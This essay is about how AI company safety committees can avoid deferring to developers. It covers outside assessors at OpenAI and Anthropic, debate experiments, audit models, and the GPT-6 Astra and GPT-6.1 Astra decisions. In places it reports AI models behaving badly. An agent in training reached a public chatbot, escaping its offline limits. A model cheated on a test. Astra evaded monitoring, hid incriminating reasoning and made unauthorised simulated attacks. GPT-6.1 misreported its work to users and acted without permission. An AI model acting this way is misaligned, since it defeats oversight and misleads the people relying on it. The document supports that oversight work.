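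On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their developers, Transluce studies how well tests reveal a model's behaviour, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The following terms come from OpenAI's announcement, as thezvi and ITPro quote it, and from reports of the assessors' own announcements:

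| Assessor | Question | Duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developer's intentions, and would safeguards detect it? | Four months, with six people | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
| METR | How did a model misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did the company's checks miss? | Not specified | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Not specified |
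| Transluce | How good and how complete are OpenAI's alignment tests? | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and approved researchers | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, and how can OpenAI fix unwanted behaviour? | Not specified | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

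A committee could use Transluce's assessment to decide whether to trust OpenAI's own tests, which is especially useful to members who can't judge a test themselves. Goodfire's assessment looks more like technical help for OpenAI. thezvi compares it to contract work and notes The Information's report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. Its research could still make OpenAI's models safer, but a committee shouldn't count it as an independent check.

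Apollo's terms are the most detailed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

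Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights. They are particularly valuable to an overseer without technical training, who might otherwise take "we found no evidence of sabotage" as good news when the assessor could not look where sabotage was most likely.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Many safety researchers thought the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's researchers can speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

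Von Arx also pointed out that none of the assessors can read Slack, which OpenAI's employees use to message one another. Messages written before anyone expected an assessment are hard to replace with interviews, because the messages show what staff were worried about at the time. Some will be private or irrelevant, but an assessor could search only the channels about one training run.

Interviews have a similar weakness when management chooses who is interviewed. Suppose 60 people worked on a training run and three of them know about a serious problem. An assessor who interviews 15 people chosen at random has about a 59% chance of meeting at least one of the three. If management chooses the 15 and leaves those three out, the chance is zero. Management could do this without trying to hide anything, for example by choosing senior people who know the run well when the three who know about the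 problem are junior engineers.

OpenAI also limited what METR would examine, acknowledging in a footnote that the first assessment would be narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. METR had also recommended employee-like access to code and computing systems. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can often approve the members of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI contests the suit, but NPR and thezvi make many of the same criticisms.

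thezvi noticed a further gap: none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, the task at the centre of Amodei's proposal. The results of that check would also have been among the easiest for a non-specialist overseer to use.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI's response doesn't answer the objection about Slack, and it only partly answers the one about interviews, because assessors can't request an interview with someone they haven't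 heard of.

thezvi and Nathan Calvin of Encode both see the agreements as useful if they are a first step. In December, researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If that happens, OpenAI's committee should treat Apollo's question as unanswered.

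### What METR found at Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks on a deeper assessment of a single question at Anthropic: whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of the change was due to AI. It finished on 29 October and published its report on 5 November. Anthropic began this work with METR before making its September pledge, and treats it as separate from the embedded programme.

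METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. On Anthropic's index of benchmark results, the rate had risen by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty.

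An overseer with only Anthropic's figures would have had a less complete picture. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate from a few months earlier. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought.

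The estimate matters because Anthropic said in August that it had not reached the twofold speed-up in its safety policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has now crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". People could accept all of METR's figures and still disagree about whether it has. If the overall rate is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone explains a rate of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). A director can ask which of the two figures the policy refers to without knowing how to train a model.

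METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Its list, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes results for unreleased models, records of computing use, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic set the scope of the interviews in advance, left out particularly sensitive topics, and withheld information in a small number of cases. METR also worked closely with two Anthropic employees who collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. They probably knew the most about the question, but relying on them could have led METR to share some of their mistakes.

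METR changed its mind several times about what might slow further progress as it got more information. It eventually found no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in this. An assessor who had stopped after two weeks might have told a board something quite different.

### Getting the full report to the board

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers that material had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it, but the public still had to rely on METR's judgment more than METR considered ideal. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, and that its staff disagreed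 about some points.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what is driving the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and could help other developers speed up too.

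This is a reasonable argument for keeping the evidence from competitors, but a poor one for keeping it from Anthropic's directors and trustees, who already handle the company's secrets. No public source shows whether they received all 100 pages. If they saw only the published version, they would have had to defer to METR as well as to management.

Accounting has a better model. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American listed company's audit committee, made up of independent directors, appoints the outside auditor, sets its pay and receives its reports directly. A safety committee could adopt the same arrangement by contract, so that it receives the assessor's full report and can discuss it with the assessor without management present. A committee without a technical member might need its own adviser to read the report, but the adviser would have the evidence.

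Overseers also have to use their powers. thezvi noted that Anthropic's trust had not requested an external review of the August risk report, and thought the trust should at least request one next time.

### Auditors in the White House accord and state bills

In late September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of meeting this commitment. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and Reuters reports that it does not specify how the independent reviews should work. A developer can therefore choose an assessor with little experience of frontier models, agree on a narrow question, and still claim to have complied.

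State legislators have also addressed outside auditors, in Illinois' SB 315 and California's AB 1405. The 2025 version of the California bill would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and collect reports of misconduct. An overseer could then find out who an auditor is and whether anyone has complained. But enrolling would not test an auditor's competence, and an auditor who checks hiring software well might not know how to test the full extent of a model's ability to attack computer networks.

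A legal duty to hire an auditor wouldn't guarantee technical expertise, because a developer could meet it by hiring someone who understands company procedures but not models. That person might competently check whether the developer kept its records and followed its policy, but would have to rely on the developer's staff to judge whether the tests were any good.

Accountants must pass examinations and hold a licence, and a public board inspects firms that audit American listed companies. AI assessors have nothing comparable, and a written examination would go out of date quickly. Regulators could instead give candidates a model with a deliberately hidden flaw, as Marks and colleagues did, and see who finds it. An overseer could ask for the same test before hiring an assessor, provided someone other than the developer chooses the flaw.

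## Making the decision and checking whether the overseer deferred

An overseer who has found a competent assessor still has to decide, usually in a meeting where management speaks first. A fixed procedure can help committee members form their own view before they adopt the developer's. The six steps below are for a committee that has one approval decision to make, such as whether to release a model, and can at least delay it.

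| Step | What it guards against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the criteria before seeing results | Moving the pass mark to suit the model | A badly chosen criterion can block a safe model |
| 2. Receive the evidence with time to read it | Approving a presentation instead of the evidence | Days or weeks of delay |
| 3. Hear a prepared case against approval | Hearing only the reasons to go ahead | A skilled critic's time, and some false alarms |
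| 4. Question dissenting staff without management present | Objections that managers have softened or left out | Friction inside the company, and claims that managers haven't yet answered |
| 5. Record which evidence came from outside the developer | Mistaking repetition for confirmation | A few hours of work, and sometimes an embarrassing record |
| 6. Write the reasons in the overseer's own words | Approving something no member can explain | More work, and a document that could be used in a lawsuit |

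The procedure takes weeks, so it doesn't suit emergencies. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. Monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A part-time committee could hardly have met in that time. It can decide in advance who must stop a run, and use the six steps after the run has stopped to decide whether to restart it.

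### Setting the criteria and reading the evidence

A useful criterion specifies a result that would lead the committee to refuse. An example is "We will delay the release if outside testers get past the safeguards in under 40 hours." A director with no technical training can see whether that happened, whereas almost any result could be said to meet a criterion like "The safeguards must be strong." The committee's adviser should help choose the number of hours. The committee should also decide what to do if a test breaks down, as METR's did when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

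Medicine offers some evidence that choosing the measure of success in advance matters. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large American trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, after researchers had to register their main measure of success in advance, only two did. Other things about the trials may also have changed, but the drop is what one would expect if researchers had previously chosen whichever measure looked best.

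A criterion can turn out to be wrong, so the committee needs a way to change it. Members could record the old wording, the new wording and the reason, then vote at a later meeting. The delay gives them time to ask whether they would want the same change if the model had passed.

Before the meeting, each member should write down whether they would approve the release and what worries them most. The chair collects these notes before anyone speaks, so that any later changes of mind can be seen. If four generalists had doubts and all four drop them after the technical member speaks, they may have heard a good argument or simply followed the expert.

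### Do lay judges do better when experts argue both sides?

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with AI models, now long out of date, as the experts. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story they could not read. In a debate, two models that could read the story each argued for a different answer over three rounds. The models could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text.

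In the comparison, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. This resembles a board that hears only from management. The judges' accuracy was:

| What the judges heard | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 60% | 48% |
| One expert | 78% | 54% |
| Two experts arguing opposite sides | 88% | 76% |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and picking the one a judge would probably find most convincing. This made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate when they heard from only one expert. A polished presentation is therefore more likely to mislead a committee when nobody is there to argue against it.

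Human judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the transcript. When judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater defending the right answer argued weakly, often with badly chosen quotations. A lay committee may therefore gain more from finding a better critic than from asking more questions itself.

The judges could also tell fairly well when they were right. When Khan and colleagues discarded answers in which the judge was less than 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%. A committee could similarly postpone a decision when its members are unsure, though unlike the judges, it may be under pressure to decide before a competitor launches a rival product.

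Results elsewhere have been mixed. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates of one or two turns did not help people answer the same kind of reading questions. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on more kinds of task, with AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but it did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge could see the same material as the debaters and its only disadvantage was being less capable.

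In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19, on which many already held strong opinions. AI debate improved accuracy by 10% overall compared with a single AI adviser, though it helped people with mainstream beliefs more than sceptics.

Debate also clearly failed in one experiment that year. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna had one model give a true answer and another defend a false one, in a single round. Even small models could persuade an AI judge to accept the false answer, often with high confidence. Unlike the judges in Khan's experiment, these judges had no verified quotations to rely on.

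### How far a quiz resembles a release decision

Release decisions are harder than the quiz Khan's judges faced. The judges were not given the story but could have understood it, while a lay director might not understand a test log even with plenty of time. The quiz also had an answer key, but if a committee holds back a model, nobody may ever learn whether it would have caused harm.

The accuracy figures don't carry over either, because the single adviser in the experiment was wrong half the time. If a developer were right about nine releases in ten, a committee that always agreed with it would be right 90% of the time, slightly more often than the people who judged debates, but would also approve every dangerous model the developer recommended. How much that matters depends on the losses from approving a dangerous model and from blocking a safe one, as in the earlier calculation.

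Both debaters had read the whole story, but an outside critic usually sees much less than the developer. Without the same records, the critic may raise objections that management can easily dismiss with evidence nobody else has seen. Giving the critic those records is probably the most important condition for the third step to work.

A large body of evidence can also make errors hard to find. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Beth Barnes, 2020) describes debates in which one side built a long argument containing a mistake. The honest side could know the conclusion was wrong without being able to find the mistake. A safety report that draws on thousands of test results could put a critic in the same position, even if nobody meant to hide anything. The critic should be able to say "I can't find the error, but I don't accept the conclusion", and the committee should ask for a simpler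 test of the disputed claim.

### Choosing the critic and hearing dissenting staff

The person who argues against approval should have real doubts. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that small groups thought better when a member really disagreed than when someone only played devil's advocate. If the committee's adviser supports the release, the committee should look for someone else to argue against it.

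The critic and management should get equal time, and each should attach a record to every factual claim. These records are a rough substitute for the verified quotations in the experiment. A lay member can't always tell whether a record proves a claim, but can see when a claim has no record.

The fourth step matters because managers can keep a disagreement from reaching the people who decide. The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that the weather was too cold to launch. Their managers overruled them and told NASA that the company recommended launching. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know the engineers still objected.

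A committee should choose which staff it hears from, rather than leave the choice to management. It can take names from the test records and from comments on draft safety reports, and add a few people at random so that an invitation doesn't mark someone as a critic. Managers can respond afterwards in writing. Staff will sometimes be mistaken, or have a grievance that has little to do with safety, so the committee shouldn't treat an objection as proof.

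Staff also need written rules on what they may tell the committee. This became more urgent in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety employees, although the company denies firing them for raising safety concerns, as Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports. The committee could adapt the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* for assessors' discussions with employees and for settling disputes.

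### Recording the sources and writing the reasons

For the fifth step, the committee can divide its evidence into tests that outsiders ran, developer tests that outsiders checked against the original data, and claims that rest on the developer's word. Outside reports that use the developer's data belong in the second group at best, however many there are. The committee can then ask whether it would still approve the release without the claims in the third group. Sometimes it wouldn't, because only the developer has the relevant evidence. It may still approve the release, but it will know how much it is taking on trust.

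The committee's written reasons should include the best argument against its decision, why the committee wasn't persuaded by it, and a finding that would change its mind. Management shouldn't write the first draft. A company's lawyers may prefer brief minutes because a court could later read the committee's doubts, so the committee should decide what form the record will take before it has a difficult case.

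In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), a trial judge had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs of his reasons almost word for word from one side's submissions. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying alone did not prove he had failed to decide the case himself. He had also rejected some of that side's arguments, which suggested that he had thought about them. A committee's members could use the developer's description of a test and still reach their own view of the result, but they would find it harder to show that they had done so than if they had written the reasons themselves.

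### Estimating what everyone missed

A committee can also estimate how many problems neither the developer nor an outside reviewer found. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. Biologists mark and release some fish, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose the developer lists 12 problems with a model and a reviewer, working separately, lists 10. Six are on both lists. The reviewer found half of the developer's problems, so if they found half of all the problems, their 10 must be half of the total. With D for the number on the developer's list, R for the number on the reviewer's and S for the number they share, the estimate is:

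Total = D × R / S = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Between them they know of 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 problems, so about four remain undiscovered. The estimate changes quickly with the overlap:

| Problems on both lists | Known problems | Estimated total | Estimated number still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 7 | 15 | About 17 | About 2 |
| 9 | 13 | About 13 | Almost none |

The last row could be dangerously misleading, because correlated errors leave problems undiscovered and also make the search look more thorough. Suppose there are 20 problems, but the developer and reviewer share assumptions about where to look, so nine of their findings are the same. Together they have found only 13 problems and missed seven, yet the estimate is about 13, so the review looks complete.

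Software engineers have used this method to decide when to stop inspecting. *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding* (Eick et al., 1992) applied it to fault lists that software design reviewers had made separately. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand et al., 2000) compared several versions of the method with real inspection data. With too few inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and they could seriously underestimate the number of faults.

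Underestimates happen partly because some faults are easy for everyone to find. People can also make the same mistakes without talking to each other. Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers write the same program separately, then ran each version on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

The overlap can also be too small. A reviewer who looks only for security problems might share just two findings with the developer's biologists, giving an estimate of 60. That estimate would reflect their different jobs more than the model. Someone also has to decide whether two differently worded findings describe the same problem, and the table shows how much one such decision can matter.

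A committee with two lists should therefore use the estimate only as a reason to keep looking. If it suggests that four problems are missing, the committee can ask for another search. An estimate of zero tells the committee little, because two lists based on the same assumptions would produce the same result. The reviewer also has to make their list before reading the developer's, because that is the only way to learn how much the reviewer tends to find. This means paying someone to rediscover problems the developer already knows about, which feels wasteful.

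### Signs of deference and their innocent explanations

The six steps leave a record that someone can later check for signs of deference. None of these signs proves much alone:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would help tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| A long run of approvals | The developer fixes or withdraws weak proposals first | Changes the overseer obtained before each vote |
| Approval soon after the final report arrives | Members had been reading drafts for weeks | The dates on which they received the drafts |
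| Reasons in the developer's words | The developer described the tests accurately | Whether a member can explain the decision without notes |
| Criteria that change after the results | The original test was faulty | Whether changes ever make approval harder |
| No recorded disagreement | The evidence was clear | The notes members wrote before the meeting |
| All the important evidence comes from the developer | Nobody else could run the tests in time | Whether the overseer asked for outside tests |
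| No requests for extra information | The developer had already supplied everything | Whether an adviser can think of something missing |

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which considers US government requests to spy on suspected foreign agents, shows why the first sign is hard to interpret. Critics called it a rubber stamp because it approved more than 99% of applications. In 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told the Senate that 24.4% of the matters submitted over three months had changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions. The approval rate did not reflect those changes. But the 24.4% was the court's own count, and a substantive change to an application may still leave most of it intact.

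A short run of approvals is especially weak evidence that an overseer defers. Suppose one in twenty of the proposals that reach an overseer deserves refusal. An overseer who refuses all of these has about a 60% chance of approving ten proposals in a row (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), while one who always defers will approve all ten. If an observer first thought both kinds of overseer were equally likely, ten approvals should raise their estimate that the overseer always defers from 50% to only about 63%. Fifty approvals would raise it to about 93%, but few overseers of frontier models have made fifty such decisions.

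### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee exists to check decisions like the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level of cyberattack ability. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. It also said that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and that it now believed the safeguards were good enough.

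The release began two days later. Organisations in a restricted access programme got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers would get the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities.

In 2024 OpenAI said that company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee could delay a launch until safety concerns were addressed. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks, leadership makes the decision and the committee oversees it.

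OpenAI doesn't mention the committee in its 1 September announcement or its release-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026). The members may have demanded the August delays, or they may have heard one briefing and agreed. The omission isn't evidence of deference, because Kolter had told O'Brien a year earlier that the committee's proceedings were confidential, so one would expect OpenAI to leave them out in either case.

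Some of the signs can still be checked against the company's conduct. OpenAI applied its highest cyber rating to its own model and accepted delays, which counts against the idea that it simply moved the threshold. But the standard for release, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, leaves a lot to judgment. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI didn't say in the announcement what refusal rate would have been too low.

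How long the committee had to read the evidence is also unclear. Almost four weeks passed between the first warning and the release, which could have been enough if members received the evidence as it arrived. If they received it with the final rating, they may have had only days.

The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and the institute's evaluation of how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but the institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, as Mint reports. Both results could be right, because the tests and the model's safeguards may have differed. A committee that knew of both results should have asked which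 test was closer to the way people would use the model.

According to the release-day summary, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from inside the company. But OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, misbehaviour becoming harder to see could explain some of the drop. A lay member of the committee could also have asked how many flags came from the model's actions alone.

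OpenAI disclosed this weakness and explained that Astra had evaded monitoring mainly in tests that told it to try, and that in other tests it broke fewer rules than Sol. This is a reasonable argument for release. But it also means that the monitoring OpenAI describes as an extra layer of protection may work worst when a model is trying to evade it, which is when it would matter most.

On 22 September, after the release, OpenAI (2026) added a note to the system card saying that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. The committee should compare these results with those it had before the release, and ask whether the new ones would have affected its view.

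### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after it released Astra, OpenAI dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes this as the company's own choice. Researchers raised the safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model deceived users more than its predecessor did, sometimes failing to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

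Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". However, it had become better at keeping up its effort when a task became difficult. Mint reports that the company had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. A generalist's opinion should count in deciding how much useful persistence to give up for safety, because that is partly a question of values.

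Neither of these accounts mentions the committee. Christiano joined it on 9 September, after Astra's release and 19 days before the news that OpenAI had shelved the next version. The timing alone doesn't show that he had any part in the decision to shelve it.

The shelving also doesn't prove that the committee is independent, because a committee that always defers would have agreed if management decided not to release the model. But management may have held the model back because it expected the committee to object, in which case the committee had influence without using its power. Counting only formal refusals would miss this influence, which is one reason a long run of approvals is hard to interpret.

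Christiano wants outsiders to judge developers by behaviour they can verify, and the committee could apply the same standard to itself. After each major release, or a decision against one, it could publish when it received the evidence, how many extra tests it requested, whether it obtained any changes and whether any member disagreed. This would not reveal how to attack or train a model. Nathan Calvin of Encode told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff, so it should also publish how many staff it has.
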